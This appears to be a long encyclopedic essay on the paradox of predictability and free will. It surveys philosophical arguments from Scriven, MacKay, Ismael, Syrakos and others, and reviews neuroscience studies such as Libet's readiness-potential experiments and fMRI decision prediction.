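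Some critics objected that Scriven had simply assumed that a person can do the opposite of a correct prediction. Scriven proposed a test in which someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have announced, so the chance that none of ten guesses matches is one in 1,024. The calculation is unnecessary, since there are only two possible announcements and Scriven can try defying both. It also assumes that an omniscient predictor would have something correct to announce, but if Scriven defies both announcements, neither is correct.

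Rummens and Cuypers point out that Scriven's conclusion about the information is mistaken because he confused what the information implies with what somebody inside the world can derive from it in time to act on it. Complete information about the world on Monday does imply what Anna will do on Friday. For example, it may imply that the machine will fail to find an answer and print "hospital" by default, and that Anna will work this out and go abroad.

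David Lewis and Jane Richardson had found a related fault in Scriven's argument in 1966. Scriven assumed that the machine and Anna both have time to finish their calculations. But to predict each other, the machine has to work out Anna's calculation about it, and Anna has to work out the machine's calculation about her. A machine might have enough time to outcalculate any given Anna, and an Anna might have enough time to outcalculate any given machine, but it does not follow that both can have enough time in the same contest.

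This is a good reply to Scriven, and some philosophers took it to dissolve the paradox altogether. They imagined a contest in which the machine secretly replaces its first prediction with a better one, Anna finds out and changes her plans, the machine replaces its prediction again, and so on until she acts. Rummens and Cuypers consider three versions of this contest:

- **Both sides need time for each step.** The faster one may win, but for every machine we can imagine a faster Anna, so there is no machine that can predict everyone.
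- **Both sides are infinitely fast.** The prediction switches back and forth between the two jobs for ever without settling, because P = not-P has no solution.
- **Only the machine is infinitely fast.** It can wait until Anna no longer has time to react and then name the job she is about to take. If she is very quick, it has to wait until her pen is almost on the contract, which is hardly a prediction.

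Their requirement that the machine print its answer at t₁ excludes all of these versions. The machine can't change anything after t₁, and Anna has until t₂ to respond. This is also why Ismael thinks speed is irrelevant.

### Does the failure need explaining?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the paradox needs no explanation. Ismael argued that no predictor inside the world can have the complete data it would need. Garrett and Joaquin reply that the paradox shows only that a perfect predictor cannot be right about a device that hears its forecast and falsifies it, which is no reason to deny that such a predictor could exist. Nobody can correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast if hearing the prediction will make you have something else, and we do not need determinism or a superhuman predictor to see why. The paradox would also arise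 for a being that did no calculations and simply received information from the future.

In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible and that we are not obliged to explain it. He thinks we should still prefer an explanation if there is one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. For instance, an unstoppable force and an immovable object cannot meet, but we learn more by discovering why neither can exist.

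He also argues that Ismael's explanation is too narrow, because a predictor that cannot *know* the complete state of the world might still guess it correctly. Suppose that Avi guesses the laws of nature and the state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to work out what her guess implies about a counterpredictive box and feed the result to the box. If Trey calculates correctly and the box works, Avi's guess must be wrong, and it will still be wrong if she changes it. It is unclear why Trey's plans should prevent her from correctly guessing facts about the past.

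Dorst's answer relies on a Humean view of laws, which Ismael defended in 2016 before she changed her mind. On this view, laws are the best summary of everything that ever happens, including what Avi guesses and what the box does, and they do not make things happen. Dorst compares them to a melody, which does not exist in full until a pianist has played all the notes. If you have to guess the melody by playing a note on the same piano, your guess becomes part of the melody, and someone could rig the game so that you always lose. If laws govern events, they are more like a stone tablet on which God has written the whole of history. If you found the tablet in your garden and used it to predict the box, you would have to conclude that you had misread it, no matter how often you checked.

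The explanation has a major drawback, which Dorst acknowledges. It works only if, when Avi makes her guess, there are not yet any facts about the future, and this view of time seems to conflict with relativity.

A simpler answer is that, if determinism is true, Avi's guess is itself a result of the past state she is trying to guess. If she had guessed differently, the past or the laws would have been different too, so we cannot hold the facts fixed and ask why every possible guess misses them. The problem again has the form P = f(P), and it has no solution if Trey carries out his plan. Ismael would probably find this unsatisfying. In stories about time travel, something always stops the traveller from killing his own grandfather, perhaps a jammed gun or a banana peel. She thinks it would be surprising if ordinary physics needed such accidents too.

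Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks that the sense of paradox comes from mixing up mental and physical notions. He describes a row of falling dominoes with two slots at the end, one near and one far, and a heavy block that fits into either. In the near slot, the block props up the last domino, and in the far slot, it lets the domino fall. You must predict what the last domino will do by putting the block in the near slot for "fall" or the far slot for "stand", so you will always be wrong.

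Syrakos then gives the same instruction without mentioning prediction. The block must be placed so that either it is in the near slot and the last domino falls, or it is in the far slot and the last domino stands. This is impossible, and nobody would think that this reveals anything about determinism. The slots mean "fall" and "stand" only because someone decided they do. He argues that the machine fails because the laws rule out what we are asking it to do, so the paradox does not show that determinism is any less strict than it seems.

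This works very well for dominoes and for the box. Anna is different because she understands the card and acts on its meaning, but if a person is a physical system, her understanding must also be part of the chain of causes, and we can still describe the failure without mentioning prediction. Ismael had already answered a similar objection in this way. She describes the predictor as a route that carries enough information to settle an event to something that reverses the event. Ismael therefore treats the paradox as a puzzle about causes, while Syrakos thinks it shows that we have asked for something impossible.

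### Predicting oneself

Syrakos also considers a computer that is part of the system it has to predict. The computer is in a sealed room with the dominoes and a mechanical arm, and it simulates everything in the room, including itself. When the simulation reaches the moment the arm moves the block, it cannot continue, because the arm's movement depends on a result the computer has not yet calculated. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the domino will stand, and vice versa.

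Even without the perverse rule about the slots, the computer could not simulate itself completely. It would need to store a full description of its future memory in its present memory, along with the program running the simulation, and there would not be enough room.

Takács thinks the paradox really arises because self-prediction is impossible. She argues that once a machine's forecast affects Anna, the two form a single system, and the machine has to predict itself in order to predict her. In her own example, Peter's brain is completely deterministic, and he uses a computer with full data about it to calculate a decision he will make later. The calculation is correct for his brain as it was when he made it. But reading the result changes his brain, because he has learned something. The computer then needs new data that include this change, and reading the new result changes his brain again,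 so each result is out of date once he has read it.

Takács moves too quickly from a change in Peter's brain to a change in his decision. If the screen tells him that he will have tea and he was going to have tea anyway, his brain changes but the prediction is still correct. To show that he can never read a correct prediction of his decision, she would need to show that he would falsify every prediction he read, which is true if he is a contrarian but not in general. She concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, but she defines it to include the claim that a predictor inside the world could calculate every event. The contradiction counts against that claim, not against the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix what Peter does.

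Takács draws on the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox of predictability to Turing's proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop or run for ever. The proof assumes that such an algorithm exists, then uses it to build a program that does the opposite of whatever the algorithm predicts. Gijsbers thinks that the paradox has the same structure, so he denies that an external predictor escapes it. If the predictor reaches its forecast by an algorithm that Anna can run, she can find out the forecast and defy it, even though nobody has revealed it to her.

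Rummens replied in 2024 that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory, and that Gijsbers's mathematical construction does not apply to real people. Syrakos objects that Turing's result is about what a program will do over an unlimited time. If people were immortal and we wanted to know whether one of them would ever say the word "abibliophobia", we could simulate the next thousand years without hearing it and still not know. But we could work out what he would say in any particular year. Likewise, we want to know which job Anna will take on Friday, not whether she will ever take one.

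A deadline seems to solve the problem for an external predictor, which can simulate the world step by step until Friday. Anna could not run the same calculation in time, because she would have to simulate herself running it, and Friday would arrive before she finished. She would then take one job or the other, and the external predictor's calculation would show which. A deadline does not help every predictor, though, since the problem remains with Lloyd's contrary decider, which also has a time limit.

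Gijsbers also asks why the paradox still feels strange once we understand the logic. He suggests that we think of reasoning as up to us, whatever our circumstances. The machine facing Anna has all the facts and makes no mistakes, so it seems it should be able to give the right answer. Gijsbers thinks this natural view of reasoning is false, and that whether someone can make a rational prediction depends partly on their situation.

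## What acting against a prediction shows about free will

Many people, on hearing that a machine might calculate everything they will do, answer that they would do the opposite. The best-known character to say this is the narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), whom critics call the Underground Man. He is a bitter retired civil servant arguing with reformers who think that people behave badly only because they mistake their own interests. He imagines that science has entered every human action in tables, like logarithms up to 108,000, leaving nobody anything to decide. Sooner or later, he says, someone would kick the tables over just to live by his own foolish will again. He thinks people will knowingly choose what harms them to prove that they are not piano keys, and he himself refuses to see a doctor about his bad liver out of spite.

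He says that if the tables could include the spite, a man would go mad on purpose. But tables that can predict spite can also predict a madness that someone chooses out of spite, and whatever he tries next. He explains more convincingly why the reformers' tables are wrong. They include prosperity and peace but omit the wish to choose independently, for which people will sacrifice both. A forecaster who knew how much the Underground Man hated forecasts could add that motive to the tables. Anna's machine would not need a list of motives, because it works from physics.

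### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who claims that people can act against what their neurons and circumstances predict may have any of three things in mind.

A person can defy a prediction she has read even in a deterministic world, because reading it is one of the causes of what she does. Anna reads the machine's card, which names the hospital, and goes abroad. The machine may have been right about what she would have done if she had left the drawer shut. Once she had opened it, the card and her annoyance at it were among the causes that led her abroad. Somebody with full knowledge of her neurons and circumstances on Friday would have expected her to go there.

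**Departing from a correct prediction one has not heard.** A prediction cannot be correct if the person departs from it, whether or not determinism is true. If Anna goes abroad, a card that names the hospital is incorrect, even if the card was only a guess. Determinism adds that a forecast validly derived from the laws and all the relevant facts cannot fail. Whether Anna was able to go abroad is a separate question. A compatibilist who follows David Lewis says that she was, and that the card would have been wrong if she had. An incompatibilist says that she was not able to if determinism is true.

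**Acting contrary to physical law.** Suppose the laws of physics require a certain neuron in Anna's brain not to fire, but it fires because she wills it to. Determinism rules this out, so if it happened, either determinism would be false or physicists would have been wrong about the laws. Libertarians like Kane do not need it to happen, but those who think that agents make their brains depart from the probabilities that physics gives need something like it.

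A person can defy a prediction of their behaviour without breaking any physical law. Syrakos, who says he would like libertarianism to be true, imagines running a simulation of every atom in his body. It shows that he will go to the fridge in two minutes. After reading this, he decides to stay at his desk for an hour watching videos, although he is hungry. He seems to have refuted physical determinism, but the result on the screen affected his brain, and a simulation of his body alone would leave that out.

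A sealed forecast would be a better test. If the machine had complete data and calculated correctly but still mispredicted what Anna did, something would be wrong with the laws it used. In practice, physicists would suspect the data long before the laws. Syrakos also considers doing the calculation in his head, so that no screen can affect him. If he could work out what physics required his body to do and then do something else, and his thoughts had left no trace in his brain that altered the forecast, he would have shown that the mind is more than the brain. He concludes that only evidence could establish this, and that the paradox of predictability provides none.

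### MacKay and the choice of breakfast

The British physicist Donald MacKay, who studied how the brain handles information, thought that the power to defy a prediction was enough for freedom, and that people would have this power even if the brain were completely deterministic. His *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, a short article for a Christian magazine, uses the example of choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. A super-observer could predict your choice if he kept quiet, but telling you his prediction would only give you another chance to make up your mind. Once a sneeze has gone far enough, though, you cannot stop it even if he tells you it is coming. MacKay proposed this as the difference between voluntary and involuntary actions.

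He published his stricter version of the argument, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, in the journal *Mind* in 1960. The blog post *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011) reproduces much of C. Tinker's defence of it. The argument applies to Anna as follows.

1. Anna's brain represents everything she believes, so her beliefs cannot change unless her brain does.
2. A scientist who knows everything about her brain writes a complete description, D, of the state it will be in on Friday morning. Anna has not seen D.
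3. The scientist's colleagues would be right to believe D and wrong to disbelieve it.
4. Anna would be wrong to believe D. If she believed it, her brain would be in a different state from the one that D describes.
5. The scientist could write another description, D₁, of the brain she will have if she believes D₁. She would be right to believe D₁. But she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because if she disbelieves it, it is false.
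6. So there is no description that Anna would be both right to believe and wrong to disbelieve.

MacKay argued that a description of Anna's brain has no claim to her "unconditional assent". *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) explains this as assent that people are logically committed to, whether they like it or not, once they accept the theory and the data. An eclipse forecast has such a claim on everyone who accepts the astronomy, because people's beliefs don't affect the moon. The description of Anna's brain has such a claim on everyone else, but not on her. MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if physics has settled it.

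MacKay's argument is about complete descriptions of a brain, but Anna's card only names an employer. Suppose she would take the hospital job whether or not she believed the card. Then she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it, so by MacKay's test the choice is not free. The test gives the wrong result for the choices people are surest of, such as Anna's choice not to steal from her parents. It also wrongly counts some involuntary events as free. Telling an insomniac that he will be asleep in ten minutes may well keep him awake, but falling asleep is not a voluntary action.

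The philosopher John Thorp made a related objection. He imagined a computer that adjusts its forecasts to allow for the person's reaction, and found that in three of his four cases the person could believe the forecast without making it false. Tinker replies, in the passages that JLS reproduces, that MacKay never denied this, because MacKay asked whether the person would be obliged to believe the forecast. That is a fair answer when the forecast comes true only if Anna believes it. When it will come true either way, MacKay has to rely on a different point, that the choice is still up to her as long as its causes run through her own thinking. This is a good point, but other compatibilists make it without any argument about predictions.

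### Is it true on Thursday?

Rummens and Cuypers think that papers by the physicists Peter Landsberg and David Evans (1970 and 1972) and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1971) refuted MacKay. The criticism they credit to Evans and Landsberg concerns what MacKay means by "true". He counts a forecast as true only if it would remain true whether or not the person was told it or believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true, which is the conclusion he was arguing for.

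A statement about the future can be true even if it would have been false in other circumstances. "The pan will boil at noon" can be true even though it would have been false if someone had turned off the gas. Likewise, "Anna will take the hospital job" can be true on Thursday even though it would have been false if someone had shown her the card with that prediction on it. Her colleagues then know before she does what she will do on Friday.

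MacKay denied that Anna was ignorant of anything, arguing that what the scientist knows about her future would not be knowledge for her if she had it. But many truths are like this. It may be true that Anna has never heard of the card, and telling her so would make it false. That does not mean it was true only for other people.

Fink, a fellow compatibilist, reaches a similar view in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. MacKay argued in his popular article that a forecaster who tried to allow for the effect of his own forecast would never finish, because he would have to allow for the effect of allowing for it, and so on. Fink replies that the forecaster might be able to solve for all the effects at once, as in an equation with the unknown on both sides. This sometimes works, as it did for the pollster's turnout forecast. If it works for Anna, there is a forecast she could read and believe without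 falsifying it, and what she lacks before she decides is knowledge.

William Hasker, an incompatibilist, objected with the story of Osmo, who finds an old book that correctly describes his whole life, including his death in an air crash, which he tries but fails to prevent. Hasker argued that if a predictor has allowed for the effect of telling a man the prediction, the man may in fact be unable to disbelieve or falsify it, even if doing so is logically possible. MacKay answered that Hasker had confused what Osmo is able to believe with what he is rationally obliged to believe.

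This is an odd basis for a defence of freedom. If a man cannot avoid a crash, it matters little that logic does not oblige him to expect it. Hasker's own requirement, though, was that nothing before a free action should be sufficient to cause it. Tinker accepts that MacKay's theory depends on MacKay's concept of freedom, so the theory gives an incompatibilist no reason to accept compatibilism.

### Taking a prediction or leaving it

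Rummens and Cuypers think MacKay was wrong to assume that freedom and unpredictability go together, but they still think defiance can show a kind of control. Contrarians defy every prediction and fatalists go along with every prediction, but other people decide case by case. They may reject a prediction because they learn that the predictor is using it to manipulate them, or because it reveals something about their motives that they dislike. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and note that a person can have it in a deterministic universe.

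Suppose the machine also prints the reasons behind its forecast. Anna, who thought she was choosing the hospital out of affection for her parents, reads that she will choose it mainly because they have spent years making her feel guilty. She might now go abroad, or she might decide that she wants to be near them anyway. Either way, she has used the forecast to examine her reasons. Whether she can act on what she finds depends on how her brain works, and some urges may be too strong. But Rummens and Cuypers see nothing mysterious in one physical mechanism overriding another. They conjecture that this ability to examine and override one's urges is an essential part of a full theory of freedom, which they do not claim to have.

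The contrarian lacks this control and is easier to manipulate than most people. Anyone who wants her to take the hospital job can get her to do so by telling her that she will go abroad. An official could get the Underground Man to see a doctor in the same way, by publishing a table predicting that he would stay at home.

The philosopher Richard Holton used defiance for a different purpose in *From Determinism to Resignation; and How to Stop It* (2013), the paper that led Ismael to the paradox. People who think determinism makes trying pointless treat it as if events would happen whatever anyone did. Holton thought predictability was more dangerous than determinism, because if we could know in advance everything that will happen, including what we ourselves will do, resignation might be reasonable.

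He answers that determinism does not make such knowledge possible. Someone who tells us what we are going to do usually gives us the means to make the prediction false, so we are not like people who have read the future and can only wait for it. This is a good answer to a fortune-teller who insists that we accept her prediction, but it does not help someone who believes that a correct prediction is written on a card in a closed drawer.

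### Answers that cannot be wrong

Ismael adds an account of what deciding is. She starts from a machine that displays its answers on a screen. Like Wolpert's devices, it must fail if someone asks whether its answer will be "no". But if someone asks "What answer is about to appear on the screen?", whatever it displays will be correct, so it doesn't need to consult any evidence and can choose the answer whose effects it prefers.

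Ismael thinks "What will I decide?" is a question of this second kind for the person deciding. Anna's sister has to work from evidence, such as how Anna has behaved before. Anna can answer either "the hospital" or "abroad" without risk of being wrong, because her decision makes the answer true. A decision is therefore like a self-fulfilling prediction, and evidence about the past does not constrain it. Ismael uses this to answer Elizabeth Anscombe's question about the difference between "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going to go for a walk". Someone who says the first is reporting what the evidence suggests, while someone who says the second is helping to bring the walk about.

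Deciding to do something does not guarantee that one will do it. If Anna decides to get up at six every day this month, she should probably expect some failures, and her past record is relevant. Ismael accepts this. She claims that a decision is new information that a person supplies and then uses, with whatever else they know, to predict what they will do.

This explains well why people do not deliberate by studying the evidence about what they will choose, but it does not show that their choices are uncaused. The machine that can put any answer on its screen without error may still have wiring that settles which answer it displays. A sceptic can accept Ismael's account and still say that Anna's past causally determines her choice, even though it does not constrain that choice as evidence.

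### Machines that can do the same

The most damaging objection to basing free will on the ability to defy predictions is that simple devices can defy them too. Ismael's box needs only two lights and a switch. Syrakos writes a short computer program that prompts the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false" and then prints the opposite. In Grünbaum's 1956 example, a computer forecasts that a homing missile will miss its target and sends the missile this information as new instructions. The missile then changes course and hits the target, which makes the forecast false. None of these devices has free will, so the ability to falsify a prediction is not sufficient for it.

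One reply is that people, unlike machines, act on what a prediction means. Syrakos thinks that meaning cannot be explained physically, and that people therefore have free will. But he admits that this view is controversial and does not follow from the paradox.

Another reply is that the box defies every prediction, whereas Anna defies one only when she has a reason to. This distinguishes her from the box, but it does not distinguish people from machines in general. Ismael points out that a more sophisticated device could weigh its other goals before deciding whether to confound a prediction. If such a device seems closer to being free, that is because it weighs its goals, which it would do even if no one made predictions about it.

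Defiance is not necessary for freedom either. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone who learns of a prediction that he will help his neighbour repair a shed tomorrow. He likes his neighbour and sees no good reason to refuse, so he helps. It would be odd to call him less free because the prediction was right. He might never defy predictions because he does not much care about them.

Compatibilists will agree that he could have defied the prediction if he had wanted to. But they would also say that he could have refused his neighbour if he had wanted to, and the prediction adds nothing to that ability.

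### Is the defiance determined too?

A sceptic will say that Anna's defiance proves nothing about free will, since earlier causes also settled that she would open the drawer, resent the card and go abroad. If determinism is true, this is correct. Syrakos says our ability to frustrate predictions may just be due to how our brains are wired.

In 2016 Ismael argued that we are free in the concrete, practical sense that we can act contrary to what people say we will do, and that this freedom is compatible with deterministic laws. Anna would go abroad if somebody told her that she was going to take the hospital job, so someone who fears only being helpless against a forecast need not worry.

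MacKay, like Hume, doubted that a choice without such causes would be any better. If Anna's brain reflects her thinking, a choice that did not depend on the state of her brain would not depend on her reasons either. MacKay thought the connection between brain and choice "would nail down more firmly your responsibility for the choice", because the person who chooses would be the one who had weighed the options. He allowed that chance might affect which facts come to mind when someone is choosing a career, but he thought this would make us feel less in control.

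Neither reply answers the consequence argument. If determinism is true, Anna's going abroad in defiance of the card follows from the remote past and the laws of nature, just as her taking the hospital job would have. No demonstration of defiance could settle the matter, because incompatibilists ask whether Anna could have chosen differently with everything up to that moment exactly the same, and telling her a prediction changes what happened before she chose. An experimenter who tells her one thing and then another can show at most that she would act differently in different circumstances, which is not in dispute.

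### Deliberating when the forecast is hidden

Almost everything that defying a prediction can show about free will depends on the person hearing it. MacKay replied that even if the observer keeps quiet, Anna still has the power to falsify the prediction, and the observer "is only denying you the opportunity". This is true in the sense that she would falsify it if she heard it and wanted to. But if the prediction takes into account that she will not hear it, she will never use that power, and it may seem that she might as well stop deliberating and wait for Friday.

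Newcomb's problem is a good test of this idea. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday a very reliable forecaster predicted what she would do. If he predicted she would take only the closed box, he put $1 million in it. Otherwise he left it empty. She does not know which he did, so she cannot set out to prove him wrong.

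Some philosophers say that she should take only the closed box, because nearly everyone who does so gets $1 million. Others say that she should take both, because the money is already in the closed box or it is not, and either way both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the closed one. The problem arises even if the forecaster is only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability p, and the player treats her choice as evidence of what he did, she should expect 1,000,000p dollars from the closed box alone and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars from both. The closed box alone has the higher expected value when p is above 0.5005.

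The two sides have disagreed for more than half a century about which reasons the player should act on. Neither side says that she need not choose because the forecaster has already predicted her choice. Her choice has been predicted whichever option she takes, so that fact cannot favour one option over the other. She still has to act, because if she takes nothing, she gets nothing.

Anna's position is similar, though no money is involved. If she had been the sort of person who gives up on hearing that there is a card, the machine would have calculated a different week for her. Ismael observes that people cannot "wait and see" what they will decide, because there is nothing to see until they decide. If Anna waits for the forecast to come true, the deadline will pass and she may lose both jobs.

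Anna would find it harder to deliberate if she knew what the card said and was certain it was right. Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet thought that people cannot deliberate about what they already know they will do, and Fink agrees that a person who is thinking of the result has stopped deliberating. But he points out that people do not think all the time about everything they know. Anna could put the card out of her mind for an hour, go through her reasons and reach the decision she had read about. Fink admits that this would be a slightly schizophrenic way to live, but he thinks her choice would still be free because she would have used her own reasons to decide.

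Merely believing that a correct card exists does not put Anna in that position, because she does not know which name is on it and can still compare the two jobs. Deliberating would be pointless if the machine had printed "hospital" because her sister had already signed the contract in her name and there was no way to undo it. But in that case her thinking would make no difference even if there were no machine.

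## How well human behaviour has been predicted so far

Anna's machine is imaginary, but researchers have forecast behaviour from brain recordings, maps of nerve cells, surveys and records of past choices. The accuracy of such a forecast can mislead us unless we know how accurate a guess would be. If 94 families in 100 avoid eviction, someone who forecasts "no eviction" for every family will be right 94% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. An accurate forecast for a group may also not help us predict what each member will do. An insurer can estimate closely how many of 100,000 drivers will crash next year without knowing whether Anna will.

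### The half-second before a movement

In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The volunteers watched a spot circling a clock face and afterwards said where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, this change began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the volunteers' reports placed the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, credit the experiment with starting a field of research. Philosophers, lawyers and scientists still argue over whether it shows that the brain, and not free will, starts our actions.

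Libet measured how long before a movement the readiness potential begins, but he did not predict any movements. The potential is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so he aligned the recordings of many movements at the moment of moving and averaged the voltage before it. This method cannot show how often the same change in voltage occurred without a movement following, so the experiment gives no measure of predictive accuracy.

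The averaging may also have created the appearance of an early decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the brain's activity drifts at random and that people move when it happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the activity x changes in each short interval Δt by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is a leak that pulls x back down, and cξ is random noise. The push alone would raise x only to I/k, which is below the threshold, and noise raises it the rest of the way.

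Suppose Anna owns hundreds of shares whose prices wander at random, and she sells each one as soon as its price reaches £10. If she averages the shares' prices at each moment in the hour before they were sold, the average climbs steadily to £10, even though nothing an hour earlier had determined that she would sell. Schurger and his colleagues argued that the readiness potential climbs for the same reason, and that the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand.

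Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by interrupting volunteers with a click at unpredictable times and telling them to move as fast as they could. If activity drifts up and down all the time, people should react fastest when the click comes while activity is near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a voltage change like the readiness potential, although the volunteers could not have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict. Schurger discusses this interpretation in a podcast interview with the neuroscientist Paul Verschure, *Aaron Schurger on free will and readiness potential*.

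Random drift may not fully explain the brain activity that precedes self-initiated actions. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, recorded activity across the cortex of mice that could pull a lever for water whenever they liked. The researchers could predict a pull three to five seconds ahead, and they found more structure in the earlier activity than random fluctuations would produce. Mice cannot report when they decided, so the study could not test when they became aware of the decision.

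### Left or right

Libet's volunteers chose only when to move. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) looked for signs of which action a person would choose. Its 14 volunteers lay in a brain scanner watching a stream of letters, pressed a button with the left or right index finger when they felt like it, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers trained a computer program on the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses and tested it on presses left out of the training.

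The program predicted people's choices correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives the range as 55–60%, up to seven seconds before people said they had decided. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind nerve cell activity, so the researchers put the true lead at up to ten seconds. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011) and found that the predictive patterns grew more stable as the decision approached. In 2013 Soon and colleagues extended the method to a mental choice between adding and subtracting two numbers, and predicted it with about 59% accuracy roughly four seconds ahead.

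The long lead time attracted more attention than the accuracy. A choice between two equally likely buttons carries one bit of information. A forecast that is right with probability p supplies 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 60% accuracy that is about 0.03 bits, so the scan leaves about 97% of the uncertainty. In a press release carried by the German news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether it can still reverse a decision it has prepared.

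Even the 60% accuracy of predictions from brain scans may come partly from habit. People are bad at behaving randomly, and after pressing left twice they may tend to press right. In 2012, Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program given only a volunteer's previous presses could predict the next one about as well as the scans had. The scans may therefore have picked up traces of the last choice as well as preparations for the next.

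*Predict or classify* (2016) raises a problem with the method. It describes a simulated chooser whose signal drifts at random towards one of two equivalent options, so nothing early in a trial contains information about the outcome. When the trials were lined up on the moment of choice, standard programs could still tell the two outcomes apart long before that moment. The signal changes slowly, so it is already on the chosen option's side shortly before reaching it. But picking the right moment to look requires knowing when the choice came, which a forecaster watching the signal as it unfolds does not know.

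### Single cells and cancelled movements

In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from 1,019 nerve cells in 12 epilepsy patients while the patients did a version of Libet's task. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. The researchers could detect a coming decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported making it, using the activity of 256 cells in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when patients chose between their hands, cells on the opposite side of the brain from the moving hand increased their firing more. It also describes experiments in which weak electrical stimulation of the same region produced an urge to move, and stronger stimulation produced the movement.

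The 80% figure is the program's accuracy at distinguishing stretches of activity just before a decision from earlier stretches, where chance would be 50%. Predicting decisions while watching someone continuously would be harder. If only one stretch in 25 came just before a decision, and the program was right 80% of the time about both kinds, then in 1,000 stretches it would correctly announce 32 decisions and falsely announce 192. Only one announcement in seven would be right.

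In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, including John-Dylan Haynes from the button study, used a computer to predict people's movements in real time and signal them to stop. Volunteers could press a pedal with one foot at any time after a green light came on. A program trained on each person's readiness potentials turned the light red when it detected signs of a coming press. The volunteers then had to stop if they could.

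They could usually stop the movement if the red light came early enough. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which describes the experiment, puts the point of no return at around 200 milliseconds before the movement. The point probably varies from one movement to the next, and there may be no way to tell when it has passed in a given case. *Probing for Intentions* (2019) reports another estimate, about 130 milliseconds, which Matsuhashi and Hallett obtained by interrupting people with sounds instead of using a computer's forecast.

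So the early part of the readiness potential does not commit anyone to moving. The red light in the pedal experiment is close to a revealed prediction, since it tells people that they are about to press, and they can prove it wrong by staying still. Libet thought the conscious mind could veto a movement without any earlier brain activity to explain the veto. *Predict or classify* includes a veto in its model but rejects that idea, attributing the veto to particular networks in the brain. The pedal experiment cannot decide between these views, because it shows only that people can stop.

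### Choices that people care about

A volunteer has no reason to press left instead of right, or to flex a wrist now instead of three seconds later. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such choices with ones that mattered to people, by asking volunteers to press a button to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice helped decide which charity would receive $1,000, while in others both would receive the same amount whichever button was pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference but seemed to be absent before the ones with consequences, a result that *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) also discusses. If this holds generally, a program trained on wrist movements might not detect Anna's decision about the hospital.

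Newer work has moved towards tasks that require thought. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), 26 people in a scanner solved versions of the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. When they had to work out the moves themselves, they paused before the first one, and paused longer if the solution had more steps. They did not pause like this when they followed prompts. The brain regions that were more active when people found their own solutions overlapped with those that earlier studies had linked to simple voluntary movements. This suggests that studies of simple movements can teach us something about real planning, but it does not show which plan a person will choose.

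enikos.gr's *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* (2026) reports a study in the journal *Imaging Neuroscience* that found strikingly similar brain processes behind free choices and imposed ones. If the processes really are similar, a scan may be a poor guide to whether a choice was free. The similarity would not show that free choices are secretly imposed, since the brain may simply carry out both in much the same way.

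Verschure (2026) argues in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* that both sides of the debate over Libet wrongly assume a free act needs a conscious trigger at the right instant. In his view, the brain's more automatic layers carry out simple, arbitrary movements, and the readiness potential reflects the brain loading a movement it has not yet released. The release takes only 20 to 50 milliseconds, too fast for brain scans or averaged voltages to show. Conscious thought mostly works on a slower cycle, evaluating past actions to shape later ones. This would explain the delay Libet found, although Verschure offers it partly as a hypothesis. It will not reassure anyone who thinks a free act needs a conscious decision immediately before it.

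### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Anna's machine uses data on her whole brain. Researchers have come closest to this with two small animals.

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The map alone still does not let anyone calculate what a particular worm will do next. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on the worm's nerve cells one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of cells. The responses differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring, partly because nerve cells also release chemicals that travel through the surrounding tissue and affect cells to which they have no direct connection. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did.

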